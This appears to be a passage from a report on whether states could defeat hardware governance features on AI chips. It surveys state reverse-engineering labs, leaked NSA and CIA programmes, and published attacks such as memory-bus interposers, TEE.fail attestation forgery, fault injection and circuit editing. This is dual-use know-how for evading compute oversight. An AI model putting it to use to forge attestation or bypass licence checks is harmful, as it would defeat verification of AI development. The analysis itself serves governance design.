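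There is little evidence that graph-network tools for analysing netlists work on real chips. Some of the tests used netlists that design software had not optimised, or circuits containing only arithmetic. Karadağ and colleagues were able to test four of the tools and reproduced the key results of one. Most failures to reproduce results are explained by missing data, but without that data outsiders can't check the accuracy that the developers report.

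A licence check is also hard for these tools to analyse because, apart from its cryptography, it is mostly control logic, the kind that Klix and colleagues could not work out in Maggie. Researchers have trained neural networks to identify control logic too, but in real designs it is often mixed in with the rest of the circuit.

The last step is working out what the circuit is for and where it might fail. In the survey's papers, experts do this entirely by hand. A general-purpose AI model that reads code well might help, since Klix and colleagues ended up with an ordinary Python program that an outside expert could understand. The survey, whose search for papers ended in December 2025, includes no test of this idea. If it works, it would reduce the need for scarce analysts, but technicians would still have to strip and image the chip.

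## State laboratories and programmes that analyse chips

Researchers with defence funding share less of their data than other researchers, so most of what outsiders know about state laboratories comes from leaks, budget papers and the laboratories' own web pages. The leaks describe attacks on commercial products, while the web pages mostly describe defensive work, such as checking that the chips in a missile are genuine. Attacks and defensive work use the same microscopes and many of the same skills, but a laboratory that can check a chip hasn't necessarily broken into one.

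### The Jamboree and Apple's A4 processor

The best-documented state effort to extract a key from a commercial processor is described in the Snowden files. The Intercept (2015) reports that from 2006 the CIA sponsored a secret annual conference, the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, at a Lockheed Martin office in northern Virginia. A 2012 NSA wiki page describes the audience as developers "trying to circumvent or exploit new security capabilities". Some speakers came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that a Lockheed subsidiary then ran for the Department of Energy.

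Two of the talks in March 2011 were about the A4, the Apple processor in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. The A4 has two keys built into its silicon, a User ID unique to each device and a Group ID shared by every device with that processor. The chip uses the Group ID to decrypt its start-up firmware, so anyone who extracted this key from one phone could read that firmware for the whole product line and search it for flaws. They still couldn't sign altered firmware, because that requires a different key. The agencies wanted the Group ID because, according to the abstracts of both talks, they depended on a very small number of security flaws, which Apple eventually fixed.

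One team tried a side-channel attack called differential power analysis, which compares many measurements of a working chip until statistical patterns reveal the key. According to the ACLU's copy of the abstract of *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*, the team had set up an iPhone 4 so that analysts could take measurements while the phone kept working, and had studied the electromagnetic signals that the phone's A4 chip gave off during encryption.

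The other talk was about removing the chip's layers to read the key directly. The researchers first had to find where the A4 stored the key, but Apple kept the design secret. The Intercept's *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple’s A4 Processor* (2015) describes their plan to narrow the search by comparing the A4 with known Samsung chips. Existing reverse-engineering reports had concluded that Samsung made the A4 and that it contained a Samsung version of a standard processor core, so it might also use Samsung's permanent memory.

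The documents do not show whether either team obtained the key. Both abstracts contain the words "if successful" and describe the talks only as progress reports. The first iPad had gone on sale about 11 months earlier, so the researchers had probably not extracted the key in that time, but the abstracts don't give a start date or the size of either team. The presenters' names are also removed, so the attribution to Sandia depends on The Intercept's reporting. A 2012 talk covered Apple's next processor, the A5, but the programme listed only a CIA contact for it and no abstract.

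In 2021 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum published a side-channel attack that recovered the User ID from an iPhone 4. They used a software flaw to collect hundreds of millions of measurements. Their result makes it more plausible that the 2011 approach could have worked, although they had ten more years of published research to draw on.

### Trusted Platform Modules and BitLocker

An earlier Jamboree talk, in March 2010, did claim success in extracting keys from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many computers that stores keys and records measurements of the start-up software. A root of trust in an AI chip would do much the same job.

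*TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker*, an abstract published by The Intercept in 2015, describes publicly known attacks that researchers had used on TPMs from five manufacturers. The researchers promised results for extracting a private key from electromagnetic signals while the TPM was still on its motherboard. They also had a new, unpublished attack that could reveal private-key information from a single measurement by targeting a common shortcut for computing with RSA, the encryption and signature method the TPMs used.

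BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, can rely on a TPM to release the disk's key only if the start-up software is unchanged. The researchers said someone with the TPM's private key could alter the measurement the TPM expected. In their case study, they changed BitLocker's stored data to keep software from noticing a modified BIOS, the computer's start-up firmware. The Intercept's article describes this as an ability to extract BitLocker's encryption keys, but Schneier (2015) points out in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?* that the source document is much less definitive.

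The abstract gives no success rate, equipment cost or working time, and it was written to promote its authors' own talk. It is still more worrying for on-chip governance than the A4 abstracts, because a host state that could do the same to an AI chip could sign false reports about the firmware on at least that chip.

### The Analysis of Target Systems budget

The NSA also had a permanent programme called Analysis of Target Systems for breaking into security products. The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) reproduces three pages about it from a classified budget request. Among other things, the programme paid for hardware reverse engineering, laboratory networks to support that work, and partnerships with the national laboratories.

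| Budget year | Funding | Civilian and military posts | Funding per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, actual | $39.4 million | 242 | $163,000 |
| 2012 | $35.1 million | 213 | $165,000 |
| 2013, requested | $34.3 million | 203 | $169,000 |

The budget was about $165,000 per post, so most of it probably went on salaries and overheads. The NSA may have paid for expensive equipment from another budget. The project to influence commercial designs, by contrast, had nearly $2 million per person.

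Analysis of Target Systems was supposed to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. The 2013 request comes to $686,000 for each of the 50, but this isn't a safe estimate of the cost of breaking one, because the same money also had to cover 40 other new capabilities, work on encrypted network connections, and data extraction from ten more hardware devices. The request doesn't specify how many of the 50 products needed work on a chip, or whether a "capability" meant complete control or a way to recover one password. The three pages also don't show how much of this plan the project achieved.

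One agency had more than 200 people doing this kind of work, spread over dozens of targets a year. A host state that badly wanted to unlock one model of AI chip could assign a team of that size to that chip alone.

### American defence laboratories

The Pentagon's chip laboratories cooperate through the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), which the Pentagon chartered in 2015 to find malicious or vulnerable hardware and software in its systems. In testimony to Congress, Gudger, Baldwin and Hamilton (2015) described core hardware laboratories across the Army, Navy, Air Force and NSA. The Naval Surface Warfare Center's division in Crane, Indiana, leads in coordinating them. By then, Crane had spent several million dollars over a few years to "greatly enhance" its ability to check chips. That is a rough price for upgrading an existing laboratory, but not for building one or training its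 staff.

The work includes destructive analysis of chips and circuit boards, according to *DoD Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) Update* (Hurt, 2016). NSWC Crane also has one laboratory for reverse engineering firmware and another for checking FPGAs. In 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a virtual laboratory through which Navy and Air Force researchers could examine chips together (DARPA, 2014). A DARPA programme supplied Crane with an optical microscope that tracks charge moving through a circuit. The microscope is meant to confirm that a chip does only what its designers specified, but an attacker could use the same information to find which part of a chip is handling a key.

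All this work is documented as defensive. *Joint Federated Assurance Center* (Nowotny, 2023) lists US Cyber Command and the NSA among the center's partners. Both also conduct offensive operations, so expertise could pass between defensive and offensive work, though the list doesn't show that it has.

Gudger and colleagues say access to design files is very important for the government to check chips affordably, and they want contracts to require suppliers to provide them. With those files, the Pentagon's checks are easier than a host state's task, even if both have the same equipment.

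The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon laboratory in California, reverse engineers undocumented chips to make replacements for parts in military equipment. Its archived web page from about 2002, *Integrated Circuit Testing Facility*, explains that staff dismantle a chip until they understand it well enough to copy it. The laboratory had electron microscopes and a focused ion beam by then. The page is good evidence that the US government could copy some chips at that time, but it gives no example of how complex they were.

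Besides the Jamboree talks, Sandia National Laboratories has a Counterfeit Detection Center that examines components for the government, according to Sandia Lab News. Sandia says its microsystems complex has more than 650 employees, but they mainly develop and produce chips, so that number can't be used to estimate the size of a reverse-engineering team.

### Programmes to image chips faster

US agencies have also paid for better chip-analysis tools. In 2009 IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a programme to analyse chips of the 22 nm generation, about three years before Intel began selling them. IARPA's *Circuit Analysis Tools* describes a second phase aimed at 11 nm. The programme covered fast imaging, working out a circuit's logic, locating faults, and editing circuits on finished chips. Chipmakers need the same tools to find and correct their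 own mistakes, so these aims don't prove that the programme had an offensive purpose. The page doesn't report whether the programme met its goals.

A later IARPA programme, RAVEN, aimed to image every layer of a 1 cm² chip of the 10 nm generation in less than 25 days. At that rate, imaging an H100 would take about 204 days, compared with the 208 years calculated from a university's microscope settings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on a target and the second extrapolates from an experiment on older chips, but the difference is so large that it would be unwise to rely on imaging time to protect a chip from a well-funded state.

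*X-ray Nanoscope for Electronics Assurance*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory by Martz, Kallman and colleagues (2013), shows where such gains might come from. X-rays can pass through a chip and record its layers together, so technicians don't have to strip it. The instrument takes a series of pictures of one small area from different angles, then moves to the next. If each picture takes $t$ seconds, each area needs $N$ pictures, the chip's area is $A$ and each small area is $a$, the scan takes

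$$T=\frac{t\,N\,A}{a}$$

A prototype took 3.5 seconds per picture and needed 100 pictures for each area of 27 by 27 micrometres, so imaging a chip 2 cm on each side would take six years. Martz and colleagues thought they could reduce this to four months with 2-second pictures and software that needed only ten of them per area. At that rate, a region 0.5 cm on each side would take eight days.

At the faster rate, imaging an H100 would take about eight and a half months. But the instrument could only resolve details down to about 50 nm, which is too coarse for the H100's finest wires. The faster times were also estimates for a machine that wasn't yet running. It needed a beam from a particle accelerator, and Martz and colleagues expected installation and development to take a year once they had funding.

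An email in the report explains why DARPA gave the instrument to Livermore. The Defense Microelectronics Activity had wanted it solely for routine reverse-engineering work, but had no X-ray source and would have needed at least two years to get the machine running. Livermore already had three similar instruments and experienced staff. DARPA's programme manager wrote that the tool was "not yet a turn-key RE [reverse engineering] solution".

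X-ray resolution has since improved greatly. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss federal laboratory, published images of a 22 nm Intel processor's wiring in 2017. In 2024 they imaged part of a 7 nm AMD processor at a resolution of about 4 nm. They showed that X-rays can resolve modern wiring, but not that anyone can scan a whole AI chip this way, because their specimens were only about a hundredth of a millimetre across or less.

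### European laboratories

Much of European governments' work on chip security is testing products before they go into passports, bank cards or official networks. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) certify products and approve the laboratories that test them. One of the French laboratories belongs to CEA-Leti, a public research institute in Grenoble. ANSSI also has its own chip-security researchers, who have published on fault injection.

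Evaluators at these laboratories attack the chips by trying to extract keys and make security checks fail. They then score each attack by the time, expertise, equipment, samples and inside knowledge it required. They work with the manufacturer's consent and often with its design documents, so this counts as defensive testing. It also gives Europe a pool of people who attack secure chips professionally.

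Police forensics is closer to what a host state would face, because investigators already hold the device and its owner won't help. EXFILES, an EU-funded project that began in 2020, brought law-enforcement agencies and chip-security specialists together to extract data from encrypted smartphones. In 2017 Germany set up an agency, ZITiS, to develop digital forensics and other technical tools for its police and domestic intelligence service. A host state would need a method that works on thousands of chips, however, while a forensic laboratory usually needs data from one phone.

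The leaked British documents that The Intercept describes are mainly about software. In 2010 GCHQ and the NSA formed a joint team that put malware on iPhones, and a GCHQ slide from that year gives the aim as "Exploit any phone, anywhere, any time". This is evidence of offensive intent, but it doesn't show what British laboratories could do to a chip.

### Chinese and Russian laboratories

Several Chinese state institutes test chips, though their public role is certification and quality control. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) assesses technology products for the government. Western researchers have linked it to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to let the centre examine Windows source code. Since 2023 the centre has published lists of processors it considers secure and reliable, all from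 Chinese companies.

The industry ministry's Fifth Electronics Research Institute (CEPREI) in Guangzhou investigates why electronic components fail, which often involves opening chips and examining them under a microscope. The State Cryptography Administration has a testing centre for security chips, and the national standard for such chips covers protection against side-channel attacks and fault injection. Private companies also work in the field, including Cellix, a Beijing company that sells circuit analysis and reverse-engineering software and applied for a stock-market listing in 2020.

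So China has people who know how to open chips and test their defences. These public activities don't show how far its laboratories have got in analysing a recent foreign AI chip, or whether they have tried to defeat the defences of one. CNITSEC's reported link to an intelligence service makes offensive use of these skills plausible but doesn't show that it has happened. China's progress also can't be inferred from the better-documented American programmes, since China may have chosen different targets and methods.

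The evidence on Russia is even thinner. Two agencies, FSTEC and the FSB, certify security products and license the organisations that test them, but a licence doesn't show that an organisation can take apart a modern processor. The GUNMAN implants prove that Soviet engineers were very good at altering typewriters in the 1970s, but they are poor evidence of what a Russian chip laboratory can do today. Russia's record of hacking computers is also poor evidence, because most of that work doesn't require opening a chip.

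### Soviet and East German copies

The evidence that the Soviet bloc copied Western chips is much better, because the copies went into ordinary computers and collectors still own them. Several ran the same software as the originals. East Germany's foreign intelligence service and the KGB each had a department for acquiring Western technology, so the engineers could sometimes work from stolen documents and equipment as well as from the chip.

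| Western chip | Approximate transistors | Copy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8080 (1974) | 5,000 | Soviet KR580VM80A, in a computer by 1979 | 5 years |
| Zilog Z80 (1976) | 8,500 | East German U880, 1980 | 4 years |
| Intel 8086 (1978) | 29,000 | Soviet K1810VM86, 1985 | 7 years |
| DEC MicroVAX 78032 (1985) | 125,000 | East German U80701, first samples in 1989 | 4 years |

The American company DEC expected its chips to be copied. Its engineers etched a message in clumsy Russian on the CVAX, the successor to its MicroVAX chip, for anyone who put the chip under a microscope. In English it reads roughly, "When you care enough to steal the very best."

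These delays include the wait before a project started and the work of building a production process, which was a serious difficulty for East German and Soviet factories, so they don't measure the time needed for reverse engineering alone. A host state that wants to disable a licence check doesn't have to manufacture anything and would avoid most of that work. But it would face a far more complicated chip, since an H100 has about 640,000 times as many transistors as the MicroVAX processor.

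The copies are also evidence of skill at reproducing circuits, which is different from skill at finding flaws in them. A factory can reproduce a circuit that its engineers only partly understand, as long as the copy behaves like the original, but someone looking for a flaw has to understand at least the part of the circuit that contains it.

### Commercial teardown firms

Governments can buy some of this analysis from companies that take chips apart for customers studying a competitor or trying to prove patent infringement. A 1984 US law on chip designs explicitly permits reverse engineering for analysis. Torrance and James, in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, describe the work at Chipworks, an Ottawa firm that merged with its competitor TechInsights in 2016. That work ranged from identifying the parts in a product to extracting circuits transistor by transistor. They wrote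 in 2009 that encryption hardware in a chip "adds a whole other level of difficulty".

TechInsights has since taken apart several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip and concluded that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made the processor dies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TechInsights had already helped to trace the earlier Ascend 910B to TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*.

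This kind of identification can be fast. In 2023, TechInsights established that the Chinese company SMIC had made the processor in a new Huawei phone with a 7 nm process, within about a week of the phone going on sale. But finding out who made a chip takes far less work than recovering its netlist, so the Huawei findings don't show how long TechInsights would need to analyse a licence check.

Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that on 9 October 2025 China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity list, which bars organisations and people in China from doing business with the company. The Chinese government would therefore have to use its own laboratories, domestic companies such as Cellix, or analysis that others had already published. Published analysis can be valuable. The A4 team used other people's reports to work out whose memory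 the chip might contain.

Governments can also hire contractors or buy the equipment. Battelle, a US research contractor, advertises a laboratory with electron microscopes, a focused ion beam, and a probe station with a laser for editing circuits. Riverside Research's *Assurance Research for Embedded Systems (ARES) Lab* describes a fully unclassified laboratory for reverse engineering and hardware attacks, which the company also uses to train new specialists. Much of the lab's equipment is commercially available, including oscilloscopes, electromagnetic probes and ChipWhisperer, a relatively cheap open-source kit for side-channel attacks that universities use for teaching.

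## Extracting secrets from security hardware and altering its circuits

Published attacks on security chips, mostly by university teams and independent specialists, show the minimum that a state laboratory could do to the same chips. They are weaker evidence about what it could do to current AI chips. There seems to be no published case of anyone extracting the private key that an H100 or Blackwell chip uses to sign its attestation reports.

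An attacker can look for flaws in a chip's firmware or logic, measure its side channels, inject faults, or open it and probe or edit its circuits. A host state that extracts a private key can forge reports, and one that finds a way past secure boot or a licence check can run the chip as it likes.

### Flaws in firmware and logic

Exploiting a flaw is usually an attacker's best option. Finding one may take months, but the resulting attack is often just a program that anyone can run without damaging the chip. Manufacturers fix firmware flaws with updates. A host state can refuse to install them, but attestation should then reveal the outdated firmware, because the chip's signed report includes the firmware version.

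*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how that safeguard failed on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Each of these chips holds a secret seed, from which it derives the keys that sign its attestation reports. The key changes with the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware shouldn't be able to sign as if it had new firmware. Using only software, researchers exploited a firmware flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then used a second weakness to read out the seed. Someone with the seed can compute the key for any version, even after an update closes the hole, so an outside verifier can no longer tell an updated chip from a vulnerable one.

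A second AMD flaw from 2026, Fabricked, depends on the motherboard's firmware, which a host state controls on every server it owns. Once the server has started, the firmware should lock the settings that route memory traffic. Tom's Hardware reports that malicious firmware can leave them unlocked, letting the server's operator read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's security model treats the motherboard firmware as untrusted, so this was a design mistake rather than an attack AMD had chosen to ignore.

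Expiring licences also require the chip to record what it has used up. If the owner can restore an older copy of its stored data, an expired licence may look valid again. PCs guard against this with a counter that can only go up, kept in a separate memory chip on the motherboard. In *Hello Again* (2026), researchers put a small custom circuit board on the connection to that memory chip and defeated the protection on Intel and AMD machines, aiming to guess the PINs that unlock Windows. One brand of memory chip leaked the key that protects its counter. On AMD machines the attack worked even if the memory chip had no flaw, because of how AMD used it. A licence counter would be much safer inside the AI chip than in a separate memory chip.

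### Side channels

A side-channel attack extracts a secret without damaging the chip. The classic recent case is TPM-Fail, which became public in November 2019. Researchers timed how long Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) took to produce signatures and found that the time varied slightly with secret numbers in the calculation, which let them recover 256-bit private keys. Recovering a key from Intel's firmware TPM took between 4 and 20 minutes with access to the machine, and about five hours over a network. The other vulnerable product was a separate chip from STMicroelectronics that had passed a formal security certification. Both companies corrected the flaw, so TPM-Fail now matters mainly as evidence that a certified chip can still leak its keys.

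Other chips have been harder to attack. Haas (2021), in *Side Channel Attacks on Real-World Devices*, spent about a year and a half on the processor in the iPhone 7. A timing attack on encryption done in software recovered all but 25 bits of a 128-bit key, leaving about 34 million possibilities ($2^{25}$), few enough for an ordinary computer to try. The processor's dedicated encryption circuits were much more resistant. Haas found no place on the phone to take a useful power measurement, and in about two million recordings of the chip's electromagnetic emissions the leakage was barely detectable. A larger set of recordings revealed the data going in and coming out, but not the key. This suggests that good circuit design can lengthen an attack from minutes to years, but it doesn't prove that a state would fail. Haas was a master's student, and the CIA-sponsored researchers who studied Apple's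 A4 had more support.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 are the most relevant to AI data centres, because they broke the confidential computing features of current servers. These features (SGX and TDX on Intel processors, SEV-SNP on AMD's) encrypt a customer's data in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it, and sign reports about what is running. But the memory sits on removable modules, and data crosses the motherboard to travel between them and the processor. An attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to observe or alter this traffic.

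Attacks of this kind date back to at least 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, observed which memory addresses a protected program used and inferred secrets from the pattern. The frequently cited equipment cost of about $170,000 comes from their work. The 2025 attacks were far cheaper. KU Leuven says the hardware for Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham, costs less than 50 euros. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics for under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it extracted a key in 45 minutes. Most of that team then extended the method to newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a hobbyist could build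 the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

| Attack | Features broken | Memory type | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys (Intel); a program's signing keys (AMD) |

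These costs cover the attack hardware, but not the server or the months that skilled researchers spent developing the method. Still, the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than 1% of the earlier figure, which is a reason to distrust any argument that an attack is safe to ignore because it needs an expensive laboratory.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processor encrypts data $m$ at memory address $a$ with a key $k$, and the result is always

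$$c=E_k(a,m)$$

The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the traffic can't read the data directly, but can recognise repeats and compare them with known values to work out a secret piece by piece. TEE.fail extracted an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation. Battering RAM instead interfered with the addresses so that two of them led to the same physical memory.

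Intel's earlier design for personal computers resisted this because it added an input that changed with every write, but it covered only 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped the extra protection when it moved to servers, where it wanted to encrypt up to 1 TB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026. New attacks also keep appearing. The Hacker News (2026) reported one in September, called DDRop, that breaks both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

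A press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack" but notes that the attacker must also control the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. This requirement is an obstacle for a thief or a dishonest technician, but a host state runs the servers and so already controls the kernel. The state would also benefit from the fact that the Battering RAM attack, according to KU Leuven, leaves no trace.

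### The effect on Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia's recent AI chips have a confidential mode that extends the processor's protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two work together on an Intel server. The links between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs, carry only encrypted data. A remote customer checks two signed reports, one from the Intel processor about the software and one from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only if the checks succeed.

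TEE.fail broke the Intel half of this arrangement. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false report about the processor and present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They used this against two applications that run on dstack, a commercial software kit, and passed Nvidia's check while the work ran unprotected. They did not extract a key from the Nvidia chip.

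For an AI agreement, this means a report can be false even if every signature in it is valid. A host state could answer an inspector's query with reports from a few compliant GPUs while thousands of others did something else. The designer can make that harder by having the GPU itself sign a statement that ties its identity to the particular computation, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the processor next to the GPU.

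The same interposer wouldn't work on an H100's own memory, which is inside the chip's package rather than in a slot. An attacker would have to take the package apart and make contact with extremely fine connections. O'Gara and colleagues still list the joins between a chip's processor and memory as a risk, because someone may be able to separate the two and reassemble them without breaching either.

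### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both said the memory-bus attacks were outside the protection their products promise. Intel said this of WireTap and Battering RAM and did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on its newer Xeon processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that this later attack affects platforms with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but did not change its position. AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently about Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), about TEE.fail, and planned no mitigation for either attack.

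The position makes commercial sense because a cloud customer who rents a server from Google or Microsoft can reasonably trust the company to keep strangers away from the motherboards. But a manufacturer will sometimes go further than its stated policy if the fix is cheap. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that needs physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released firmware fixes for it in December 2025.

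Existing remedies depend on knowing who has the machine. After TEE.fail, some services began to check that a server is in a trusted cloud data centre, and Intel suggests that platform owners identify which machines they control. These measures don't help under an AI agreement, because the party with physical control is the one the inspectors want to check. A governance feature would need hardware whose manufacturer treats the owner as a potential attacker, and today's server processors don't meet that requirement.

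### Fault injection

Fault injection usually makes a chip skip a security check rather than reveal a secret. A well-timed fault may make the chip accept unsigned firmware or enable a debugging function that the manufacturer had disabled. The effect normally disappears when the chip restarts, so the attacker has to repeat the attack or leave a device attached that repeats it automatically.

In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin disturbed the supply voltage of the Tegra X2, an Nvidia processor for cars and robots, and bypassed its entire secure boot process. They could run their own code with the highest privileges and extract keys that the chip uses later in its start-up. The Tegra X2 is older and much smaller than an H100, and Nvidia has had years to add countermeasures. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of whether any such countermeasures work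 on its data-centre chips.

Attackers can also cause faults with software. Rowhammer attacks access the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. In *GPUBreach* (2026), researchers used Rowhammer on a desktop or workstation GPU to gain access to all of its memory, then tried to steal private keys from another program on the same GPU. Each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond, while copying the whole memory took over ten seconds, so they first had to narrow down where the keys would appear. They recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

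At a 4.4% success rate, an attacker has little chance of recovering one particular short-lived key, but about 67 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of recovering a key that the program uses repeatedly. Data-centre AI chips use a different kind of memory, so the result may not apply to them. The attack also would not directly expose a well-designed root of trust, which keeps its private key out of general memory, but any governance software that handles secrets in GPU memory would be at risk.

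*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that memory attacks generally require less of the attacker than fault injection. That fits recent results on server processors, most of which involve memory or firmware.

### Probing the Infineon chip

Probing means touching the wires inside a working chip to read their signals. In the best-known public case, Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist with his own consultancy, described in February 2010 how he had broken a TPM from Infineon, the largest maker of such chips. He needed six months to work out the attack, according to *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010), an Associated Press report.

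Tarnovsky opened the chip, got through the mesh of wires that protects its surface, and used a very fine needle to read the unencrypted instructions passing to and from memory. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software. He expected the method to work on all Infineon chips with the same design, including those in the Xbox 360 and in satellite television equipment, but couldn't be sure about other manufacturers' chips. The chemicals he used were ordinary commercial products. Robertson doesn't report what the rest of the equipment cost or how many chips Tarnovsky ruined.

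Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and that independent tests had found the attack required too much skill to affect many users. One of its vice presidents added, "you are just attacking one computer." The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standards for TPMs, said it had never claimed that a physical attack was impossible given enough time, equipment, knowledge and money.

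This was a fair answer for laptops, but a host state has everything on the Trusted Computing Group's list. If one person could do this in six months, a funded team with a supply of spare chips should be able to attempt something harder. The remark about one computer still holds for secrets unique to each chip. But the instructions Tarnovsky read could also reveal a flaw shared by the whole chip family, which would make the six months' work useful against every chip in it.

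### Why small features make circuit editing harder

A focused ion beam can do more than a needle because it can cut a wire or add a new one. An attacker might use it to disconnect a protective mesh, bring a hidden signal to the surface, or fix the output of a licence check at "valid".

The difficulty on advanced chips is mainly one of geometry. The beam has to dig a hole to reach the target wire, and it can't dig one that is arbitrarily narrow and deep. If the deepest hole it can usefully make is $R$ times as deep as it is wide, then reaching a wire at depth $D$ requires a hole of width

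$$w\ge\frac{D}{R}$$

If $R$ is 10 and the wire lies 5 micrometres below the surface, the hole must be at least 500 nm wide. On a chip of the H100's generation, the finest wires are about 30 nm apart, so the hole would span about 17 of them and would probably destroy circuits the attacker needs. On a 180 nm chip, the same hole would span about one wire and the gap beside it.

An attacker can avoid much of the wiring by working from the back of the chip. AI chips are usually mounted face down, so the back of the silicon is accessible once the cooler is removed. If technicians thin the silicon until only half a micrometre covers the target, the minimum hole width falls to 50 nm. That is still wider than the spacing of the finest wires, and the transistors now lie between the technicians and the wiring. Editing a signal may be easier where it passes through an upper layer, because the wires there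 are wider and further apart. Designers can respond by keeping sensitive signals in the lowest layers.

Published work doesn't seem to establish a chip generation at which editing becomes impossible. Most published focused ion beam (FIB) attacks are on smart cards and small controllers, whose features are much larger than those of modern chips. But IARPA's Circuit Analysis Tools programme covered circuit editing on much finer chips, so US intelligence agencies evidently thought that the limit could be pushed further. Helium and neon beams also cut more finely than the usual gallium, though they remove material more slowly. It would be risky for a treaty to assume that a state can't edit a modern chip, but reasonable to assume that each edit is slow, often fails and requires rare skills.

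The purpose of the edit also determines how much the chip must withstand. An attacker reading out a key needs the chip to survive for only a few minutes at low power, but one who wants it to run without a licence needs it to train models for years, at up to 700 watts for an H100, with thinned silicon and a package that has been opened and closed again.

Spreading a governance feature across the chip would make editing even less attractive. Ansari describes a proposal for 10,000 security blocks on one chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100. If an attacker had to edit every block and each edit took an hour, one chip would take more than a year of instrument time. But every block would be exposed, with no protective enclosure around them all. The blocks would also be identical, so an attacker could use a single logical flaw to defeat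 all 10,000 without any editing.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, find limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. They also point out that AI chips are hard to enclose because they need heavy cooling and fast connections to other chips.

An attacker would therefore usually try other methods before a focused ion beam (FIB). Stealing a signing key or finding a firmware flaw damages no chips, and the resulting attack is easy to repeat. Side-channel measurements and fault injection need more equipment but leave the chip working. Even a team that uses a FIB would probably use it to read out one chip's firmware and search that for a flaw, rather than to edit the chips it wants to use.

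### Two readings of the record

Hardware security modules, the hardened devices in which banks and other organisations keep their most valuable keys, are the closest commercial equivalent of a strongly protected root of trust. Many have sensors that erase the keys if someone opens the case. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that the security community had broken every module it had managed to obtain. If that is right, a host state with thousands of AI chips should expect to break their protections too.

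The remark is one expert's summary, unsupported by a list of modules or attacks. Researchers can obtain old or cheap modules more easily than the best ones, and a team that fails may never publish. "Broken" can also mean anything from a programming error that the manufacturer fixed within weeks to the extraction of every key. But the remark fits the cases above, in which small teams defeated certified TPMs, server processors and an Infineon flagship.

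The iPhone is the main counterexample. Millions of people would like to remove Apple's restrictions, and hackers used to publish programs that do this, known as jailbreaks, soon after each release. Public jailbreaks for recent models have become rare. The most powerful kind exploits the BootROM, the first code the phone runs, which nobody can change after manufacture. Haas counted only eight known exploits of this kind across all iPhone models up to 2021. A company that controls both hardware and software, and corrects its mistakes in each new generation, can apparently make public attacks much less common.

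A lack of published exploits doesn't prove that a device is secure, though. Haas explains that researchers have good reason to keep a powerful exploit secret, because Apple would fix it and competitors would benefit. A state has even more reason. The eight also include checkm8, published in 2019, which worked on every model from the iPhone 5 to the iPhone X, more than 60% of the iPhones in use. Apple could not fix the flaw without recalling the phones. It remained publicly unknown for about seven years after the first of those models went on sale. An equivalent flaw in an AI chip could let an attacker disable the controls on every chip of that model.

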